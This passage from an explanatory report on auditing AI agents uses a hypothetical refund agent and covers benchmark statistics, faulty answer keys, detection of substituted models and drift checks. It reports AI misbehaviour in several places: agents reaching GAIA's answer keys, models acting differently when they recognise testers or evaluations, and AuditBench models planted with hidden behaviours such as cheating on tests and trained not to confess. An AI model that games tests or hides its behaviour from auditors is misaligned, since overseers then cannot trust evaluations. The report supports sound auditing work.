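where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 items from c. This is 1 for six right answers, 5/15 for five and 1/15 for four. The family's score is the product of the values for its four questions, which is the chance that all 16 drawn answers are right. A single wrong answer among a family's 24 therefore lowers its score from 1 to one third.

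The five best models got 96–98% of single answers right, but averaged only 85.8% on the family score. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Small differences in single-answer accuracy also became larger on the family score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on families.

Such a drop is partly arithmetic. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, only 61% of families would have 16 right answers in a row. The top models did better because their mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, like the steady agent, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes, like the erratic one.

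The variants exposed failures that repeating one question would have missed. In most families where one of the 12 best models made a mistake, it had trouble with only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

Scores also depended on how much reasoning the model did before answering. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score fell from 92.4% at its highest reasoning setting to 74.3% at its low setting. If the refund agent's supplier tested it at a high setting and runs it at a lower one to save money, the test result would overstate how well the agent performs in use. More reasoning helped much less with pictures, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The retailer should therefore include customers' photos of damaged goods in its test if the agent has to judge them.

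The researchers deliberately selected for weaknesses, keeping a question only if at least one model in a trial group had failed it, so these percentages do not estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but this does not show that people are more reliable, because the researchers did not ask them to repeat an answer or try the variants.

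### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model normally draws each token at random, so some variation is intentional. Developers can usually control it with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should in theory give the same output.

Rabanser and colleagues used that setting wherever the provider allowed it, and the agents' behaviour still varied. One cause is rounding. As with training, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider processes requests from many customers together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. So the same refund request may produce slightly different probabilities at a busy hour than at a quiet one.

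The difference is usually far too small to matter, but it can change the output when two tokens are almost equally probable. If "approve" has a probability of 40.001% and "check" has 40.000%, a tiny change can put "check" first, and everything the agent writes afterwards follows from that word. An agent that takes twenty steps has many chances to diverge. On τ-bench, the simulated customer can also reply differently from run to run, so some of the measured inconsistency may come from the customer rather than the agent.

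An auditor should spread repeated runs over different days and times of day, and use the same sampling temperature the agent will use with customers. Testing at temperature zero may make the agent look more consistent than it will be in use.

### How many tests are enough?

If an agent gets 180 of 200 randomly chosen requests right, its success rate in the test is 90%. The 95% interval around a success rate a measured on n independent requests is approximately

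a ± 1.96 × √( a(1 − a) / n ).

For a 90% success rate over 200 requests, the formula gives a margin of ±4.2 points, or a range of roughly 86–94%. Halving the margin takes four times as many requests. The formula fails near 0% and 100%. For example, it gives a margin of zero for 200 successes out of 200. Near these extremes, auditors should use an exact interval or a correction such as Wilson's.

Related requests widen the interval because they carry less information. If the requests come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between failures within a group, the margin grows by a factor of

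√( 1 + (m − 1)ρ ).

Among the 12 best models in Kelly and colleagues' test, this correlation was between 0.09 and 0.20 within a family. If the 200 refund requests are 50 requests worded four ways each, with a correlation of 0.20, the margin grows from 4.2 to 5.3 points.

Repeated runs are an extreme case. If an agent always does the same thing with the same request, ρ is 1, and running 40 requests five times each measures its success rate no more precisely than running them once. The margin around a 90% success rate would be 9.3 points, even with 200 results. If an agent's failures are purely random, ρ is 0 and each repeat counts as much as a new request. Auditors don't know in advance which kind of agent they are testing, so they should use new requests to measure the success rate and repeats to measure consistency.

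Kelly and colleagues use the bootstrap, which avoids estimating ρ. A program draws 136 families at random from the 136 in the benchmark, putting each back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the score and repeats the procedure many times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Because the program draws whole families, the interval accounts for the similarity of questions within a family. For the best model's family score of 92.4%, the margin is 4.3 points, even with more than 3,000 answers.

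If the refund agent never pays the wrong customer in 3,000 independent runs, an auditor can conclude only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. An agent that failed once in 1,000 runs would still pass this test about 5% of the time. At that rate, a retailer with 50,000 requests a month could still see up to about 50 payments to the wrong customer each month. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

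This limit also depends on the runs being independent. If the 3,000 runs were 600 requests repeated five times, and the failure depends on the type of request, the auditor has effectively tested only 600 cases, and the limit is about 1 in 200.

### Wrong answer keys and wrong graders

These calculations assume that the auditor knows which answers are right. In τ-bench, the answer key was often wrong. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues reviewed its tasks by hand in *SABER* (2025). In one retail task, the policy required exchanges to be for a different version of the item, but the key listed an exchange for the identical one. In an airline task, the key included a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allowed one only after a change or cancellation, and the customer wanted neither. An agent that followed the policy in either case would have failed the task.

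In another 53 of the 115 retail tasks and 31 of the 50 airline tasks, the instructions to the simulated customer left out something important. For example, they told the customer to pay with "the credit card" when two were on file, and the answer key accepted only one.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and ran the agents again. GPT-5's success rate rose from 45.3% to 78.9% on the airline tasks, and from 77.1% to 81.4% on the retail tasks. Clearer instructions may also have made some tasks easier, so the wrong answer keys may not explain the whole rise. But a buyer who relied on the original airline score would have badly underestimated the agent.

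Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 had such errors. Agents' calibration looked much better on the remaining tasks. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The maintainers have since released corrected task sets, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

τ-bench is not unusual. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual review of 200 random tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, which found errors in 68 of them. BIRD's own team later revised the benchmark, but left 47 of the 68 unchanged.

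Benchmarks that select for difficult questions are especially prone to this problem. Suppose 2% of a set of questions have wrong answer keys, and a good model fails 5% of the others. If a researcher keeps only the questions the model failed, about 29% of them will have wrong keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports this effect in image benchmarks built from a model's failures. Kelly and colleagues selected their questions in a similar way, but then checked them carefully and discarded 115 of 251 families for ambiguity, wrong answers or similar faults.

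**Automated graders.** Reading tens of thousands of answers by hand is impractical, so researchers often have another model compare each one with the key. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro for this. A second model reviewed the answers graded as wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. This suggests that the grader rarely failed correct answers, but the review did not cover the answers it passed, so it could not show how many of those were wrong.

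Model judges can also miss errors in the answer key. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, two judges working together missed about a third of the wrong labels that a person found in one group of images, and almost all of those a person found in another.

A lenient grader can change the verdict on claim B. Suppose the refund agent's true success rate is 86%, and the grader accepts 98% of right decisions but also half of the wrong ones. The measured rate is

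0.86 × 0.98 + 0.14 × 0.50 = 0.913,

so the agent appears to exceed 90%. To correct this, people should grade a random sample of the decisions that the grader passed and another of those it failed. From these samples the auditor can estimate the grader's two error rates and work back to the true success rate, though the extra uncertainty widens the interval.

An agent can also succeed by finding the answer key. According to Princeton's tracker, agents working on GAIA had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and many went straight to online copies of the benchmark. The researchers have since blocked access to both.

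### A test of claim B

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. The more precise wording of claim B already specifies the conditions (the requests of an ordinary month) and the standard (the written refund policy).

The retailer and the supplier still have to decide what counts as a failure when the agent refers a request to staff. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success if an agent recognises that it cannot support a decision and asks for help, but an agent that referred every request would then score 100%. A reasonable compromise is to count a referral as correct only if the policy requires one, and to report all other referrals separately. Refunds of the right amount made without the required identity check should also be reported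 separately, since a grader that checks only the final payment would miss them.

The auditor draws 600 requests at random from a recent ordinary month, with at most one per customer so that the cases are independent. The supplier must never have had access to these conversations, because otherwise the agent may have been trained on them.

The agent works on a copy of the order database, so it cannot pay out real money. The auditor restores each order to its state before the customer wrote. Otherwise, the agent could look up the refund that staff paid, much as the agents on GAIA could find the answers.

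To make the answer key, two employees who know the policy decide each case independently, without seeing the agent's decision or the original one. A third settles disagreements. If the policy doesn't determine the answer, the auditor removes the request before running the agent, replaces it with another random one, and reports how many such cases there were. A simple program can then compare the agent's decision and amount with the key, so the main test doesn't need a model to grade it. Afterwards, the employees should check all the failures and a random sample of the successes, because even a careful key will contain some errors.

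**The runs.** The auditor uses the same settings as the live service and spreads the runs over several days.

| Part | Requests | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 600 | 1 each | Success rate |
| Repeats | 100 of the 600, chosen at random | 4 more each | Outcome consistency, share right five times out of five |
| Rewordings | The same 100 | 1 for each of 5 rewordings | Success rate compared with the original wording |
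| Faults | The same 100 | 5 each, with failures in the database and payment tools | Success rate compared with normal conditions, number of double payments |

This takes 2,000 runs. An employee should first check that the rewordings haven't changed the correct decision. In the fault runs, some payments should go through even though the agent receives an error message, to test whether it simply tries again and pays twice.

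After each run in the main test, the auditor also asks the agent for its confidence in its decision. If most errors fall among the least confident decisions, the retailer can send low-confidence decisions to staff.

Only the main test decides claim B, and the auditor sets the thresholds beforehand. With 600 requests and a 5% risk of error, 553 or more correct decisions support the claim, 527 or fewer contradict it, and any number in between leaves it unproven. If the agent's true rate is 93%, it has about an 81% chance of reaching 553. A supplier who is confident of a rate only slightly above 90% should ask for a larger sample.

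If the agent gets 558 right, the auditor can write, "On 600 randomly chosen requests from October, version 2.3 reached the prescribed decision and amount in 93% of cases (95% interval: 91–95%)." This supports claim B for that version and that month's mix of requests.

Suppose also that the agent got only 75 of the 100 repeated requests right all five times. Claim B would still be true, because it concerns the average and not consistency across repeats of the same request. A retailer that cares about consistency needs a separate claim in the contract, for example that the agent will handle at least 85% of requests correctly five times out of five.

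## Whether test results hold for the deployed system

Suppose the refund agent passes the October test, with 558 of 600 requests right. This result can mislead the retailer about how the agent will treat customers in the following months if the supplier serves a different model from the one it tested, if somebody later changes the system, if customers send a different mix of requests, or if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

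### Checking which model answers

A provider can save money by answering requests with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Asking the model for its name doesn't reliably reveal the substitution, because models sometimes misidentify themselves. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 38 of 102 models identified themselves as a different model at least once. Kimi K2.5, for example, sometimes said it was Claude.

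Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing outputs instead. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, and tests whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same source. To measure the similarity of two replies to a prompt, the researchers count the positions at which both have the same token. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy:

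MMD = (average similarity of two trusted replies) + (average similarity of two service replies) − 2 × (average similarity of a trusted and a service reply).

Suppose two trusted replies match in 20 positions on average, two service replies match in 22, and a trusted reply and a service reply match in 15. The MMD is then 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If the same model wrote all the replies, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD close to zero. Shuffling the labels, as in the collection-wide test for training data, shows how large the MMD could be by chance.

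In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected compressed weights or a hidden watermark in a median of 77.4% of trials. It always detected a completely different model, except when both models were from Meta's Llama family, when it sometimes missed the swap in about a quarter of trials. In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The test does not identify the cause, and a provider may have compressed the weights or implemented a setting incorrectly. But some services' replies differed more from those of Meta's weights than a completely different model's would have.

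For a model with private weights, the trusted replies have to come from the developer's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used this approach on unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. They found 17 resellers, whose services appeared in 187 research papers, and tested eight models from each of three resellers. They also used a fingerprinting tool, which sends a set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. In three more, the match was correct but unusually weak.

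The researchers also tried both methods on services they had set up themselves, so they knew which ones had substituted a model. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. The two-sample test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. The resellers in the study worked outside the developers' official channels, so little can be inferred from the results about how often an established provider substitutes a model.

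A service can also pass an identity check and still perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the model's fingerprint but scored about 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with 83.82% for Google's own service. The cause is unknown. Conversely, one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that scores only 1.7 percentage points lower than GPT-4o-mini on one set of science questions. An auditor who looked only at that score would probably have missed the swap.

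### When only some requests go to another model

A provider may use the cheaper model for only a fraction ρ of requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. Dilution is much harder to detect than full substitution because the MMD is proportional to ρ². If full substitution gives an MMD of 12, replacing 10% of the replies gives 12 × 0.1² = 0.12, which ordinary variation can easily hide.

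Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. This requires a copy of that model. For each reply, the auditor calculates

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²),

where s_t is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to token t, and H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of this quantity if the model itself had chosen the token. A reply with a high z contains many tokens that the model finds improbable.

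Honest providers also change the replies, for instance by using a different sampling temperature or adding their own instructions. These changes tend to affect all the replies, whereas a substitute model affects only those it writes. The auditor therefore recalculates z at many temperatures, keeps the temperature that brings the total closest to zero, and counts the replies whose z is still above 3.

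The researchers set the alarm threshold by generating replies from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For each combination, they found the count that an honest service would exceed in only 5% of audits, and they used the highest of these counts as the threshold. On 26 commercial services that they treated as honest, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits.

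The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect a provider that replaced 10% of the replies from Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute model | Detected from short replies | Detected from long replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, served by another company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer | 42% | 0% |

Qwen3.6-27B is the previous release of the advertised model. When its developer served it, the test detected the substitution from long replies at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of 400 requests were replaced. Still, this was a clear improvement. On short replies, with the same allowance for legitimate settings, Gao and colleagues' test never detected a 10% substitution by the other company's version. Neither did a rank test, which compares each reply from the service with about 100 from the auditor's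 own copy (*DiFR*, 2025).

When Mei and colleagues didn't allow for settings that discourage repetition, they wrongly flagged the developer's own service in 26.9% of audits based on short replies. Even with their full allowance for legitimate settings, they flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions in 79% to 99% of audits. A flag is therefore a reason to ask the provider what it changed, but it doesn't establish fraud.

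A dishonest provider can also prepare for the test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprinting.

### Changes after the test

A service may change after it passes a test. The supplier might edit the agent's instructions or connect it to a new payment tool, and the developer of the underlying model might release an update. To detect such changes, the auditor can send the agent the same control requests on a schedule and compare its decisions with those it made at the time of the main test.

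The auditor first has to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Suppose the auditor runs the same 100 control requests 30 times in the two weeks after the October test. The agent always gets 85 of them right and always gets 5 wrong. It gets each of the other 10 right about 80% of the time. The average score is 93. Only those 10 requests make the score vary, so its standard deviation is √(10 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.3. With 100 new requests each week, the standard deviation would be about 2.6, so a change is easier to notice when the requests stay the same.

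The alarm threshold also has to allow for the number of checks. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and staff will soon ignore the alarms. In this example, an alarm set to go off at 88 or fewer correct decisions has a 0.09% chance of going off in an ordinary week and about a 4% chance in an ordinary year.

If an update makes the agent fail five of the requests it used to get right, each weekly score has a 62% chance of being 88 or below, and the auditor has a 98% chance of noticing within four weeks. A lower threshold would reduce false alarms further, but the auditor would take longer to notice real changes.

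The agent may also score differently at busy and quiet hours. The auditor can apply Mei and colleagues' rule for legitimate settings by measuring the normal range separately for each condition and setting the threshold low enough for the worst of them. This makes the alarm less sensitive, so the auditor should include only conditions the retailer is willing to accept.

If an update fixes four requests and breaks four others, the total score stays the same, so the auditor should also compare the decisions request by request. To check the wording of the replies, Gao and colleagues suggest using their two-sample test with earlier replies from the same service as the reference. The auditor should keep that reference fixed, because comparing each week only with the previous one could miss a gradual decline.

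The supplier can see the control requests in its logs, so it could recognise them or unintentionally train a later version on them. The auditor should therefore keep a second set in reserve and use it only occasionally. If the agent's score on the regular set stays at 93 while its score on the reserve set falls, the supplier may have recognised the regular set or trained on it.

### What the auditor can say about claim C

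Claim C covers only the model, so the supplier could change the agent's instructions, tools or reasoning setting and the claim would still be true. The retailer should ask for a broader promise: "The model, instructions, tools and settings in service are those of version 2.3 as tested in October, and we will announce any change in advance."

To test this, the auditor can choose 25 requests during the October test and save ten of the agent's replies to each. The auditor then sends the same requests to the live service from ordinary customer accounts with orders that match those in the test database. The order dates have to be the same number of days before each run. Otherwise, a return deadline may pass between the runs, and the same agent will correctly make a different decision.

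If the two sets of replies differ, the auditor can write that the live system does not behave like the tested one and ask the supplier why. The difference contradicts the broader promise, but claim C may still be true, since new instructions could have caused it. If the test finds no difference, the auditor can write, "On 5 November we found no difference between 250 replies from the live service and 250 from version 2.3." This is only modest support for claim C, because the test could have missed a closely related model and would probably have missed one that answered only a tenth of requests.

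Mei and colleagues' test would be more sensitive to such a mixture, but running it requires the agent's weights and instructions. If the supplier cooperates, the auditor could instead compare a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the file on the live servers, and check the record of every change since October. These checks would provide stronger evidence than a similar writing style, provided the auditor can confirm that the inspected servers handle the customers' requests.

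If the supplier rents the model from another company, however, it may not have the weights either. Its log would show only the model it requested, which may not be the one that answered. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes this problem for customers of hosted models, who usually see only the finished output. The supplier would need an assurance from the other company. Without one, the auditor should report this part of claim C as unverified.

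Whatever method the auditor uses, the conclusion applies only to the period of the check. Weekly control requests can extend that period, but the auditor should say how large a change these requests would probably detect.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Even an unchanged model can perform differently in a new setting. Epic Systems, a US maker of patient-record software, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the first version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it.

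Epic reported that its sepsis model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an evaluation based on nearly 40,000 stays in their own hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two thirds of sepsis cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

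Both AUC figures can be correct, because Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its start from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which doesn't help the doctor much. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that was not clinically meaningful.

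A later study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on signs of infection and organ failure, and replaced the formula's fixed coefficients with a model that can learn from each hospital's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had already adjusted the model to their own patients.

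| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

This time, Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were close to what the hospitals found. Wong and colleagues also ran the first version on the same patients, and its AUC ranged from a poor 0.65 at one hospital to a good 0.84 at another. They used one definition of sepsis throughout, so the range came from other differences between the hospitals.

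Even with a good AUC, a hospital still has to choose the score at which to raise an alert. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before one was available (last column of the table). At Michigan, these patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases.

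A hospital can learn whether test results hold for its deployed model only by testing the model on its own patients. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

The retailer has already tested the agent on its own requests, but January's mix may differ from October's, as in the earlier example of gift-card orders. Suppose the agent gets 95% of ordinary requests right, but only 60% of those from people returning a gift that somebody else bought. If gifts make up 5% of requests in October, the overall success rate is

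0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%.

If gift returns make up 20% of requests in January, the overall success rate falls to 88%. Claim B would then be true in October but false in January, even though the agent hadn't changed. The auditor can anticipate this by reporting a success rate for each type of request and recalculating the overall rate for other months. The October sample would contain only about 30 gift returns, which gives a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points for that type, so the auditor should test extra gift returns.

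### When a model recognises the tester

An AI model can also respond to signs that someone is testing it. In August 2026, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study of how models respond to the user's identity. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the names, e-mail addresses and occupations of 280 people: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented members of the public.

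For each identity, Claude completed about 100 examples of each of four tasks. It predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded other replies and responded to requests that might be harmful. The tasks were worded the same way for every identity, so the identity should have made no difference.

The average effect was small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems. It gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect was much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5.0 points less confident in its own behaviour and 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. The researchers found no evidence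 that anyone had sought such treatment, and think it is almost certainly an unintended result of training.

In a follow-up test of 24 models from six families, 22 gave Askell lower confidence ratings than ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. When the test with all 280 identities was repeated on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, AI safety researchers again had some of the largest effects, but Askell ranked only 45th. The second-largest effect was for an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An auditor can't assume that an unfamiliar name will prevent the effect if the e-mail address identifies the employer.

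Reading the model's reasoning is becoming less useful for detecting this. In the tests with Askell's identity, GLM-4.6 mentioned who the user was in 64% of its reasoning records and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest Claude and GPT models in the study did so in less than 3%, although their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

These results probably exaggerate the risk for refund decisions. The researchers chose tasks that had shown an effect in a small trial, and they found no effect in several tasks with clearer right answers. They also mostly measured what models said about themselves, not how well the models did important work.

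### Test recognition in system cards

Developers report a related problem in their own evaluations. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that it was being tested. The company explained, "we do not trust it to be representative of behavior" in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A model may also recognise a test without writing this down, so Anthropic has begun to look for signs of recognition in the model's internal calculations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports such signs in about 29% of test transcripts. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, the model cooperated more with harmful requests. Deception and power-seeking changed little, and the model still misbehaved less often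 than two earlier Claude models did without suppression. Recognising tests had therefore made some results look better than they should have, but it didn't account for most of the model's good behaviour.

Anthropic's later system cards contain similar findings. For Claude Opus 4.8, it reported "only modest behavioral effects" from the model's awareness of being tested. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, it described the rates of test awareness and reasoning about grading as "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic made these measurements itself, and internal signals are an imperfect guide to what a model has recognised.

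For the refund agent, an auditor can measure the effect of identity by running the same 600 requests twice, once from the audit firm's accounts and once from ordinary customers' accounts. Suppose the agent gets 16 requests right only for the auditor and 4 right only for the customers. Its success rate would then be 2 percentage points lower for customers. Random variation between runs alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time. This comparison can't reveal the effect of something present in both runs, such as a database that is obviously a copy.

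### Should auditors sample real use instead?

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors cannot rely on test environments alone. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), he says they need a way to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being audited. Records of real use provide such a sample. They cover real customers, real orders and the current mix of requests, so the auditor doesn't have to imitate them.

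Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that sampling random interactions is enough. "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen," he told Krywko. A sample of last month's conversations cannot show how a model would respond to an attack nobody has tried. It is also unlikely to include a very rare failure, and if it does, the harm has already occurred.

How much this objection matters depends on the system. A retailer receives thousands of refund requests, can judge them against a written policy, and can correct most mistakes later. It would be reckless to wait for an example to appear in the records of a model that might help somebody make a weapon. Even for refunds, the retailer needs to run tests before launch and use sampling only afterwards.

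Suppose the retailer draws 300 live decisions at random in January, and two employees find that 87% were correct. That is 6 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors, below the October result. To find the cause, the auditor can run the same 300 requests on the saved copy of version 2.3, with each order restored to its earlier state. If the copy also gets about 87% right, January's requests are probably harder. If it gets about 93% right, the live system has probably changed, or the agent behaves differently in a test.

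## How often auditors find a defect that is known to be there

Suppose the refund agent is more generous to customers who say they are journalists. The earlier tests would probably miss this, because a random sample of 600 requests might not include any from such customers. An auditor can look for hidden behaviour like this by questioning the agent at length. But if the search finds nothing, the retailer needs to know how often the same search misses a defect that is there.

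To measure how often auditors find a known defect, researchers train models to misbehave in particular ways and have auditors who don't know what the defects are look for them. The share of planted defects that the auditors find is the auditing method's detection rate. To measure false alarms as well, researchers must include some models without a planted defect.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an early trial in which an AI auditor found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

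### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of 56 models for *AuditBench*. All are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, some flatter the user, while others agree with users who are wrong or subtly favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They fine-tuned some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaves this way.

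Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy, so the researchers trained them not to confess, in two ways. The milder method used conversations with the confessions edited out. The stricter one also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions gave 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always instruct the target model and talk to it, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each target model in each configuration, or 896 audits per configuration.

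| Extra tool | How it works | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | The target continues plain text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | The target writes the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | The tool writes the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% |
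| The same three tools, one input at a time | The investigator writes each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The investigator reads about 50 conversations that another auditing program had with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's activations in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

For the batches, another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the investigator gets all the results at once.

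The 58.0% averages very different results. When the investigator used text completion in batches on document-trained models, it succeeded in 86.6% of audits with the milder training against confession and 82.6% with the stricter training. The four groups of models are equally large, so the success rate on models trained on demonstrations must have averaged about 31%. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may write more of them when it continues a text. Training data would rarely include such documents about a real defect, so 31% is probably a better guide to real audits than 58%. On demonstration-trained models with the stricter training, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

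The investigator's success also depended on the defect. In ordinary conversation, it recognised an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. With Petri, it recognised the first defect in 37 audits and the second in 41.

### Why a good tool may not help the investigator

Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them in isolation but didn't improve the audits, partly because the investigator often failed to use them. In two thirds of the audits where the investigator had text completion without batches, it never tried the tool.

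A noisy tool can also distract the investigator. Under honesty steering, models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. With Petri, the investigator asked the target about a third as many questions as usual, and often used them to check ideas from Petri's summaries.

Finally, the investigator had trouble working out what the evidence meant. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the answers the tests expect. A tool that reads activations pointed to programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might avoid some of these mistakes and so achieve higher detection rates with the same tools.

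### Did access to the model's internals help?

The five tools that needed white-box access raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on demonstration-trained models with the same training, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stricter training.

For individual defects, the benefit could be large. In one group, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits using ordinary conversation. With an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, the investigator found it in 14, but with text completion in batches, the investigator found it in 15.

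These results are weak evidence against white-box access in general. The study covered five tools used by a small model, and the investigator couldn't fine-tune the target. The best conversational tools also require more control than many black-box auditors have, because ordinary chat services don't let a user write the model's reply or remove the conversation format. The retailer can only send messages to the refund agent, so its auditor's position would be closer to that of the investigator with a 35.5% success rate.

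A newer white-box tool did better. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours. They then trained one small addition to the weights that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. When they attached it to the AuditBench models, the investigator succeeded in 59% of audits, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best other white-box tool. These comparison figures differ from AuditBench's current ones, so the 59% can't be set directly against the 58.0%. (Sheshadri and colleagues corrected a fault in some models' training data and repeated their experiments, which may explain the difference.)

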